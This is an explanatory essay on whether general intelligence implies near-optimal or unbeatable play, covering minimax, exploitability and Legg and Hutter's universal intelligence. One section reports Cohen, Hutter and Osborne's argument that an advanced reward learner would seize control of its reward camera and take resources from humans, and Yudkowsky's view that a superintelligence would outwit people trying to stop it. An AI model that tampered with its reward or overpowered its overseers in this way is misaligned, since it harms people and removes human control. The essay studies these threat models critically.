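# Does general intelligence imply near-optimal play? Optimal moves, unbeatable players and real strategic settings

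## What do "optimal" and "unbeatable" mean in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrow its vocabulary, and some assume that a sufficiently general intelligence would find the best move, or something close to it, in any strategic situation, and would therefore beat less able opponents. This assumption combines a claim about how well a player chooses with a claim about who wins. Game theorists have proved that in some games a player can guarantee not losing on average, whoever the opponent is. But their proofs cover fewer situations than the assumption requires, and "optimal" has a narrower meaning in them than in ordinary speech.

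### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome, for whatever reason. When chance affects the result, the relevant payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

A strategy, unlike a single move, is a complete plan that specifies what to do in every situation the game can reach. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, illustrate the difference with a version of matching pennies in which the players move in turn. The first player shows heads or tails, and the second sees the coin before showing one too. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and otherwise loses 1. The first player has only two strategies, heads and tails. The second has four, because each strategy must include a response to heads and a response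 to tails. One of the four, "show the opposite", always wins. A strategy can also be random, such as showing heads with a probability of one half. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a game of perfect information as one where only one player moves at a time and that player knows every action so far. Matching pennies played in turn fits this definition, as do chess and Go, but poker does not because the players hide their cards.

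In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In a general-sum game, the players can gain or lose together. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Turocy and von Stengel's version, each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other receives 0.

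A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against the others' given strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response both to cooperation (earning 3 rather than 2) and to defection (earning 1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in this game. A defector never earns less than the opponent, so defection is unbeatable in a narrow sense, but two defectors earn 1 each when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

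Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. But playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nash's examples, two players each pick one of two options. Each gains 1 if they pick the same option and loses 10 if they differ. Agreement on either option is an equilibrium, but if each player follows a different one, both lose 10, though neither has made a mistake by the theory's standard. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game because, as Nash observed, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that it therefore makes sense to speak of one player's equilibrium strategy on its own in these games, while in general only a full set of strategies,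 one per player, can be an equilibrium. Speaking of "the optimal strategy" without mentioning the other players thus makes sense mostly in two-player zero-sum games.

### Reasoning backward from the end

An ordinary person can become unbeatable at tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns putting a cross or a nought in a three-by-three grid. The first to get three in a line wins, and if the grid fills up with no line, the game is a draw. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are fewer than 20,000 arrangements. A patient person can work out the result of best play from each one by starting with finished games and working backward.

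The value of a finished grid is its result, which anyone can see. A grid with one empty square has the same value as the finished grid that the last move produces. With two squares left, the player to move compares the grids that each move leads to, whose values are now known, and picks the better one. Repeating this step leads back to the empty grid. Game theorists call this method backward induction.

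In one line of play, cross opens in the top left corner and nought replies next to it, in the middle of the top row. Cross takes the centre and threatens to complete the diagonal, so nought has to block in the bottom right corner. Cross then takes the middle square on the left side, threatening both the left column and the middle row, and nought can block only one of them. Working backwards from there shows that nought's first reply was already the losing move, though nothing on the grid looked dangerous at the time. Nought could have held the draw by replying in the centre.

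The method, applied to the whole game, gives a draw from the empty grid. Someone who has learnt the right replies can therefore draw against any opponent, however intelligent, as long as the opponent can only place marks on the grid. Past a fairly low level of skill, greater intelligence doesn't help a player find better moves.

The same method works beyond tic-tac-toe, in any game where two players with opposed interests take turns, with perfect information and no dice, under rules that guarantee play will end. In every such game, either the first player can force a win, or the second player can, or each can force at least a draw. This result is called Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913.

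Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper into English and concluded that most modern accounts get it partly wrong. Zermelo didn't use backward induction, and he allowed games to go on forever, counting them as draws. He wanted to define the value of a position mathematically, without relying on subjective notions such as a "perfect player". He was then mainly interested in how long a player in a winning position needs to win. He answered that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, but his proof had a gap. The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár closed the gap in a 1928–29 paper, which Schwalbe and Walker say contains the first clear and general statement of what is now called Zermelo's theorem.

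The theorem does not determine which of the three cases holds for a given game. Zermelo did not know which holds for the opening position of chess, and he remarked that with an exact answer chess would "lose the character of a game at all". Proving that a perfect strategy exists does not identify the strategy, and researchers call a game solved only once they have worked out the answer. Even a perfect player can lose. In matching pennies played in turn, the second player can force a win, so the first player can lose every round without making a mistake.

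### Mixing, and the minimax theorem

Backward induction fails when players move at the same time or hide information from each other, because a player then doesn't know which position to reason from. In such games, a random strategy can be better than any fixed one. Take a zero-sum game in which one player picks a row of the table below while the other picks a column. Each number is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

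| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom row | −1 | 1 |

A row player who always picks the same row can lose 1, whichever row it is. A column player who always picks the same column can lose 2 on the left or 1 on the right. So with fixed choices, neither player can guarantee losing less than 1. Measured by the row player's payoff, the two guarantees are −1 and 1, which leaves a gap of 2.

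Now suppose the row player picks the top row with probability *p*. Against the left column the average payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* − 1. Against the right column it is −*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 − 2*p*. The row player can guarantee only the smaller of the two. Since the first rises with *p* and the second falls, the smaller one is largest where they are equal, at *p* = 2/5, where both are 0.2. Because this mixture earns 0.2 against each column, it also earns 0.2 against any mixture of columns. By the same arithmetic, the column player can pick the left column with probability 2/5 and hold the row player's average payoff to 0.2, whatever the row player does, so there is no longer a gap between the two players' guarantees.

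The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928), states that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value *v*. One player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that concedes at most *v* on average. A strategy with such a guarantee is a minimax strategy. In symbols, max min *u* = min max *u* = *v*, where *u* is the row player's average payoff, which the row player maximises and the column player minimises. On the left side, the row player commits to a mixture of moves first and the column player responds; on the right side, the order is reversed. Committing first is never an advantage, so the left side clearly can't exceed the right. Their equality is more surprising. A minimax player can therefore publish the whole strategy in advance, including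 its probabilities, and an opponent who knows it perfectly still earns no more on average than the value allows, as long as the outcome of each random draw stays secret until the move.

The theorem also covers games with hidden information, such as poker, where mixing takes the form of bluffing. Turocy and von Stengel describe a large firm that is equally likely to be in a strong or a weak position against a startup, and the startup can't tell which. A strong firm always announces a rival product, while a weak firm can either announce one as a bluff or give up the market. After an announcement, the startup stays in or sells out. The two payoffs always add up to 16. If the weak firm never bluffed, the startup would sell out at every announcement, so the weak firm would gain by bluffing. If it always bluffed, the startup would stay in, and the weak firm would do better by giving up the market.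 In equilibrium the weak firm bluffs half the time, the startup stays in with probability 3/4, and the large firm averages 9 of the 16.

Most real players fall short of minimax play. Exploitability measures by how much, as the value of the game minus what a strategy earns against its worst opponent. Suppose the row player in the table picks each row half the time. This earns 0.5 against the left column, which is more than the minimax strategy earns, but 0 against the right column. An opponent who always picks right therefore holds the payoff to 0, so the exploitability is 0.2. The flaw lowers the row player's payoff only when an opponent exploits it. Against a minimax column player, the half-and-half player still averages 0.2, because that opponent's mixture gives every row strategy 0.2.

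The column player in this game loses 0.2 a round even with perfect play, so a fair contest has the players swap roles. Someone who plays minimax in both roles earns at least 0.2 a round as the row player and loses at most 0.2 as the column player. This player is unbeatable in the sense that no opponent can come out ahead on average. Someone who instead mixes half and half in both roles can lose 0.5 a round as the column player (to an opponent who always picks the top row), which is 0.3 worse than the value. Over the two roles, a well-informed opponent wins 0.25 a round, which is the average of this player's two exploitabilities, 0.2 as the row player and 0.3 as the column player. This holds generally because the values of the two roles cancel, which explains why many papers, including *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), use "exploitability" for the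 average over both players. A player is unbeatable when that average is zero and near-optimal, by this standard, when it is small.

### Safety and profit

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the minimax strategy is to choose at random, picking each move with probability 1/3. Whatever the opponent does, this player can expect to win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third, for an average score of 0. No opponent can beat this player on average, even one who knows the strategy.

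A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally still averages 0 against an opponent who always plays rock. Always answering with paper wins 1 a round, but loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors. A player can also favour paper without playing it every time. Playing paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter each, earns 0.25 a round against the rock player and risks losing 0.25 a round to someone who plays scissors. A better mixture earns more for the same risk: playing paper seven times in twelve, rock four times and scissors once earns 0.5 a round against the rock player, and still loses no more than 0.25 a round to anybody. But any strategy that exploits a weak opponent can itself be exploited, because equal mixing is the only strategy without a weakness, and it averages 0 against everyone.

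Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because no move is a blunder against a player who chooses all three moves with equal probability. If the table above had a third column with a payoff of 3 to the row player in either row, a sensible column player would never choose it. If a careless one did, the minimax row player would get 3 without changing strategy. How much a safe player gains from other people's mistakes depends on whether the game allows such plain mistakes.

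### Four standards for a good player

Discussions of game-playing skill move easily between four standards, and a player can meet one of them and fail the others badly.

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a particular opponent. Finding one requires knowing or correctly guessing how that opponent plays, and the strategy may be worthless against someone else. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it loses every round to one who always plays scissors. People usually mean a best response when they say that a clever player would find the best move.

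Under the minimax theorem, a player can be safe against every opponent without knowing anything about them. Exploitability tests for this safety, but it can be a crude measure of strength. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A worst-case opponent beats both every time, so both have the highest possible exploitability, even though the first plays far better chess. The paper proposes also measuring how hard it is to learn to beat a player, for instance by how much training an opponent needs.

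A superhuman player can reliably beat the best human players. Being superhuman is a weaker guarantee than safety because it covers only human opponents. It is also impossible in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, where an informed person can always draw.

A match result shows only that a player is better than that particular opponent. Match results don't even give a dependable ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock beats one who always picks scissors, who beats one who always picks paper, who beats the first. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem that can arise when researchers rate programs against a fixed set of rivals. A program may score well by exploiting those rivals' particular weaknesses and still be very easy to exploit itself. Timbers and colleagues measured how far a match score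 can mislead. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, they set a program trained by a general-purpose learning method against CFR+, an algorithm designed to approach an equilibrium. The trained program lost about 0.72 units a game. Against the best possible opponents, it would have lost about 2.4 units a game on average over the two roles, slightly more than a player who picked every move at random.

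## Why would a general intelligence be expected to play near-optimally?

The people who make the strongest case mostly claim that an advanced AI would beat humans, or would choose too well for humans to improve on its choices, rather than that it would find the best move. Neither claim requires optimal play. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls an agent "efficient" if humans can't improve on its judgements. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped to found, explains the term.

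### Efficiency relative to humans

An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to some person and within some domain, if that person can't predict which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. For example, we shouldn't expect even a superintelligence to estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in a star exactly. But if a human has a good reason to think that the estimate will be 10% too high, the superintelligence can think of the same reason and correct for it.

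Yudkowsky's model is the stock market. The price of a heavily traded share is often wrong, in that it later moves a lot, but hardly anyone can reliably predict the direction. Traders who could predict it would buy or sell until the price reflected what they knew.

Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy humans can think of, given the same options. Suppose such an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone argues that it would adopt plan X, and someone else notices that plan Y would produce more paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI won't adopt X, unless people have missed a flaw in Y or a merit of X. He doesn't conclude that it will adopt Y, since there may be a better plan that no human has thought of.

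*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies this test to the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI that tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, which they were using in December 2024, whether the villain had more effective options, and it produced a long list. They argue that an AI smart enough to be dangerous would notice any flaw in its plan that a cinema audience can see.

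A player is efficient only relative to someone else. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to most people, who can't find a better move than his by studying the board, but not relative to Stockfish, a leading chess program. The gap in skill also has to be large. A moderately stronger opponent usually wins but still makes some blunders that the weaker player correctly recognizes. When an efficient player seems to blunder, an ordinary player should doubt their own analysis instead.

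An efficient agent can still be far from optimal. If the best possible strategy for a task scores 100 and the best that any human can devise scores 60, an agent that scores 61 is efficient relative to all humans but gains only 1 of the 40 points available beyond the best human strategy. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* includes a stronger standard, performance that is "strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal" in every cognitive domain. The second half is needed for games like tic-tac-toe, which nobody can play better than a well-informed human.

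A reader's comment below Arbital's article on efficiency offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient. Suppose that it corrects every bias it knows about, and that it is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. Then it can predict any error that humans can predict, and will already have corrected it. The logic is sound, but the second premise assumes most of the conclusion. It is an open question whether a general intelligence would satisfy that premise, and it could fail to do so in ordinary ways. For example, someone who has glimpsed one poker player's cards can foresee mistakes by much better players at the table who haven't seen them.

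Another commenter objected that few arguments about superintelligence rest on efficiency, because the safety problem already arises with systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways. The reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but called it "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power", without specifying how much is enough. In the article, Yudkowsky describes instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains. He denies that corporations are efficient, since they often persist in mistakes that outsiders can see. When he wrote it, he didn't think that even the best chess programs were so strong that every move that looks bad to a human must actually be good.

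### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky had earlier used chess to argue that an observer can foresee what a superior intelligence will achieve without foreseeing how. A weak player can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, another former world champion, because anyone who could do so reliably would play as well as Kasparov by making the predicted moves. But the weak player can predict the result. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't guess whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident of arriving because he knows the friend's destination and trusts the friend to get there.

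Unpredictable moves don't by themselves show skill. An opponent who moves at random is also hard to predict, but a competent player expects to beat them. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary program that replaces Kasparov and picks each move at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would have given to Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky would find the program about as hard to predict as Kasparov, but it would play much worse because it would occasionally make a terrible move that Kasparov would have avoided.

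So the forecast is only as reliable as the evidence that the player is strong enough. Kasparov had a long record of wins against excellent players, but there can be little evidence of a new kind of player's strength. For example, in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a top professional at Go. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suggested that a game against a truly superhuman machine might look even to human observers until the machine won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and he added a note admitting that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the article. He maintained that some of his points held for computer chess, where the machines' superiority was no longer in doubt.

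The 2025 supplement uses Carlsen as its example instead of Kasparov. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Carlsen's being smarter at chess mainly means he'll win, probably even if he starts without one of his rooks. They argue that people who expect to find a winning move against a superintelligence that wants them out of the way are underestimating their opponent in a way they never would in chess.

That extension needs more than efficiency. Someone who knows the right replies at tic-tac-toe can't improve on a perfect opponent's moves, but still doesn't lose. Chess also limits what either side can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a chess program can surprise a novice with moves the novice never imagined, but the novice still knows it won't knock over the board. An agent that acts in the wider world could surprise people in many more ways. This strengthens his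 case for caution, but it also moves the argument away from chess, the setting that made the forecast so reliable.

### "If winning is possible"

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) state a claim about winning as an explicit premise. Their paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions earn it a numerical reward. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would take control of the process that delivers the reward.

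The argument starts with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera reads. Under the first four of the paper's six assumptions, the agent tests these hypotheses, for example by holding a sheet with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the sheet, and from that point the agent acts to make the camera read a 1 for as long as possible.

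This brings it into conflict with people. In a summary for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, but people need some of that energy to grow food. Assumption 5 is that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out, which would include taking over the world. Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to be able to beat a suboptimal one in a game "if winning is possible". Here, humans are the suboptimal players in a contest over energy.

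Without Assumption 6, the agent would have a weaker motive to try to take everything, and might well fail if it tried. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that people would switch off an agent that did anything alarming without being able to take over, so an attempt would be a poor way to earn reward in the long run. He doubted that the argument applied to less capable agents.

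Much therefore depends on what "sufficiently advanced" means. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize on AI risk, Cohen defined it as "capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to". He accepted that on this definition Assumption 6 amounts to little more than the claim that dangerous AI is a coherent concept. An agent that can take over the world can, by definition, beat the people who would try to stop it. The definition makes the assumption hard to deny, but it leaves open how intelligent, or how general, an AI must be to meet it. Cohen didn't expect a merely human-level AI to be an existential risk, except by helping to create more advanced ones, and he declined to comment on "merely Einstein-level agents".

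*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), an earlier paper that Cohen co-wrote, remarks that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner could be called an artificial general intelligence. The assumption that generality implies winning needs the converse, that a general intelligence is also a sufficiently advanced agent.

Cohen bases the assumption mostly on judgement rather than on a theorem about games. He told the interviewer that it "seems pretty clear to me", and in the essay he wrote that he seriously doubted very advanced agents would have any difficulty outwitting people over resources and infrastructure. He put a 5% chance on the assumption failing for at least 1% of the extremely advanced agents that incautious groups would run. He had deliberately biased all the essay's probabilities towards human survival, so his actual estimate was lower. Because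 the assumption is about "winning", it covers only games that somebody can win. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, points out that it is less clear what "superhuman" means when both players can gain.

### General methods and specialist engines

Games provide the best evidence that a general method can produce very strong players. Ismail, a political economist, gives a short history of game-playing programs. In 1992 TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself, passed the average human level but couldn't beat the best players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a top professional at Go. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go.

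AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go. It started from the rules, played against itself and learned from the results, without studying human games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess couldn't play Go.

Nobody knows how close those players came to optimal play, since chess and Go are too large to solve. The nearest comparison is checkers, where researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Cohen pointed out in his interview that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had the rules from the start, so they could calculate what each move would do to the board. No one can supply a program with the rules of the real world, so an agent acting there would have to learn the effects of its own actions.

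General methods also seem competitive with specialized ones when players hide information, though not dominant. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes matches in some fairly obscure games, where networks trained with policy-gradient methods beat networks trained with methods designed around game theory. Policy-gradient methods gradually adjust a network towards actions that have produced higher rewards. In Timbers and colleagues' Leduc poker match, however, the purpose-built CFR+ beat the general-purpose learner.

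Another argument is that a general agent doesn't need to play well unaided. A person with a phone can beat any grandmaster by copying an engine's moves, without understanding them. An AI that can write and run software could do the same, and could train a new engine where none exists. So a general-purpose model that plays chess poorly on its own may still play very well with access to tools.

Cohen's essay comes close to this argument. It mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Both solve problems that people picked out of a larger task because the answers would be useful. Cohen expects a very advanced agent to be better than people at spotting such problems.

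The argument is convincing for chess but weaker where nobody has written down the rules, because an engine needs a list of possible moves and a way to score the results. In a negotiation, much of the difficulty is working out what the other side wants and what it might do, and an agent that gets this wrong will build an engine for the wrong game. The opponent may also have an engine, and two people who copy the moves of the same chess program play equally well, however much they differ in intelligence.

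### From a best move to a win

Neither efficiency nor Assumption 6 depends on finding the best move. The stronger assumption, that a general intelligence would find that move and therefore win, requires four things to be true.

1. A best move exists. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, it can mean a move that belongs to a minimax strategy, whoever the opponent is. In other games the best move usually depends on what the others do, as in Nash's example of two players who need to pick the same option.

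2. The agent has enough information to find it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the example of a lottery. Some way of acting would lead the reader to pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. Before the draw, no amount of intelligence can identify the ticket if the lottery is fair.

3. The agent finds it in time. A program could in principle search chess to the end and choose a perfect move, but the search takes time, and an ideally rational player would lose none. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* concludes that no possible program can play as that ideal player would.

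4. Finding it decides the outcome. Perfect play earns only a draw at tic-tac-toe against an informed opponent, and it can't save the first player in matching pennies played in turn. Cohen and colleagues allow for such cases with the words "if winning is possible", so anyone who applies their assumption to a real contest must first show that the contest is one the AI could win.

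## Can general intelligence be defined as finding the best move?

General intelligence can be defined so that it requires good play. An agent that regularly failed to find the best move, or one close to it, would then not count as generally intelligent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition of roughly this kind. It works tolerably well for a single agent in an unfamiliar environment, although it depends on a choice that the mathematics doesn't settle. Other players and the limits of real computers cause more problems.

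### A score for every possible agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that phrase into a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins were heavily biased, a good agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

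The score of an agent is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, represented as a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and *μ* is an environment. The sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For instance, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter call the total, Υ, the agent's universal intelligence.

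The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests reward people for following this principle. The expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

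The formula's rankings of some agents don't fit the claim about best moves. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but it scores very low overall because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and it is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. Suppose the shortest program for chess against a particular opponent is 1,000 bits long, which is only a guess. That environment's weight is then about 10⁻³⁰¹, and losing every game would reduce an agent's score by at most that much. So an agent can be very intelligent by this measure and hopeless at chess. Legg and Hutter claim only that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

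The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier. It starts by treating the formula's weights as probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probabilities of environments that predicted the observation and sets those of environments that ruled it out to zero. It then considers every sequence of future actions and observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment, and even if *K* were known, the planning would take an impractical amount of computation. This also makes Υ hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can calculate the measure only asymptotically, approaching the true value as it runs for longer.

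"Best" here means best given what the agent knows. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a story in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Whoever answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person has learnt to say yes, but the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim person who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer. Under a definition like this, an intelligent agent won't necessarily get the best result on any particular occasion, or even do better than a stupid one.

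### The weighting decides what is best

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula uses the language of a "reference machine", a particular universal computer that runs the programs. They thought the choice of machine made little difference. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to every length.

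The reassurance holds for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it fails for an agent that acts. They built a set of weights, the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI, which Hutter himself had proposed, follow any computable rule they choose. If the rule is "do nothing", the prior gives a very high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. The agent therefore does nothing, and because its observations always match this hypothesis, it never finds evidence against it. It would break the rule only if it expected almost no reward from obeying.

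The damage can be severe even in easy tasks. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each digit it correctly predicts in a sequence of zeros and ones, and the prior makes it dogmatic about a rule that gets only every third digit right. It will keep getting a third of the digits right, although guessing by coin toss would get about half right.

If AIXI uses one set of weights and the formula for Υ uses another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With suitable weights in the formula, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Leike and Hutter also examined Pareto optimality, which doesn't depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy, because for any policy there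 is some environment that rewards it and penalizes the others.

Nobody has managed to define a natural reference machine, so it is hard to exclude dogmatic weights as contrived and use natural ones instead, even though Leike and Hutter agreed that their own machines were unnatural. Requiring a short translation program from the ordinary machine doesn't exclude dogmatic weights either. For a dogmatic prior that keeps the agent obedient until its expected reward falls below one in a thousand, the translation takes only about ten extra bits. The length of a translation also depends on the machine used to measure it, which somebody has to choose first. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

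An agent that explores more than AIXI does can use experience to overcome a bad set of weights. Leike and Hutter mention a design that converges to the best achievable reward, on average over time, whatever the weights. But it has to try actions that are probably disastrous by its own estimates, and it can meet the requirement by entering a trap where every action is equally bad and therefore equally "optimal". Leike and Hutter left open which criterion is right for a generally intelligent agent.

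Other critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to weight them. Without Occam's razor, the formula would still need weights, because it has to combine infinitely many environments.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to undermine any attempt to define general intelligence this way. They apply when every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a learner has seen some objects labelled "yes" or "no" and has to guess the labels of two more. If all labellings are equally likely, the two unseen labels are yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no with equal probability, whatever the learner has seen. Any pair of guesses therefore gets one label right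 on average. A brilliant learner and one that ignores the data both average 50%, however many labels they have to guess. Similar theorems cover search and optimization.

Bruce Edmonds argued from the No Free Lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems assume equal weights, which their formula doesn't use. They are right, though the theorems do show that no method is better than the others on every assumption about the world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a point similar to theirs about machine learning: the theorems assume a world with so little structure that seen examples reveal nothing about unseen ones, and a preference for simple explanations is enough for learning wherever the data are simple. The theorems allow one agent to be far better than another in a world with regularities, and they have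 little bearing on chess, whose rules aren't picked at random from all possible rules.

### When the other players are reasoning too

In Legg and Hutter's formula, an opponent is part of the environment. This works if the opponent is a fixed program, since the agent can learn how it plays and exploit that. It is harder to make sense of when the opponent is also trying to predict what the agent will do.

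A simple guessing game shows the difficulty. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't be more than 100, so it makes no sense to guess above 67. If nobody guesses above 67, it makes no sense to guess above 44, and if everyone sees that too, the limit falls to 30, then to 20, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero.

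Rosemarie Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 students play for money. In the first round the average guess was about 37, so the target, two-thirds of the average, was a little under 25. Nobody chose zero. A guess of zero would have missed the target by about 25, more than any guess between 1 and 48. Many guesses were near 33, the best guess if the others choose at random and average 50, or near 22, the best guess if the others choose 33. Over four rounds the guesses fell towards zero, so the best guess fell too.

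Defenders of the definition can fairly say that a real general intelligence would know something about students and guess 25 instead of zero. The best move is then the best response to a particular crowd, and finding it depends on knowing that crowd rather than on reasoning about the game. A visitor who knew the group well could beat a much better mathematician. And if the crowd consists of equally clever agents all forecasting one another, there is no fact about the crowd, independent of their forecasts, for any of them to discover first.

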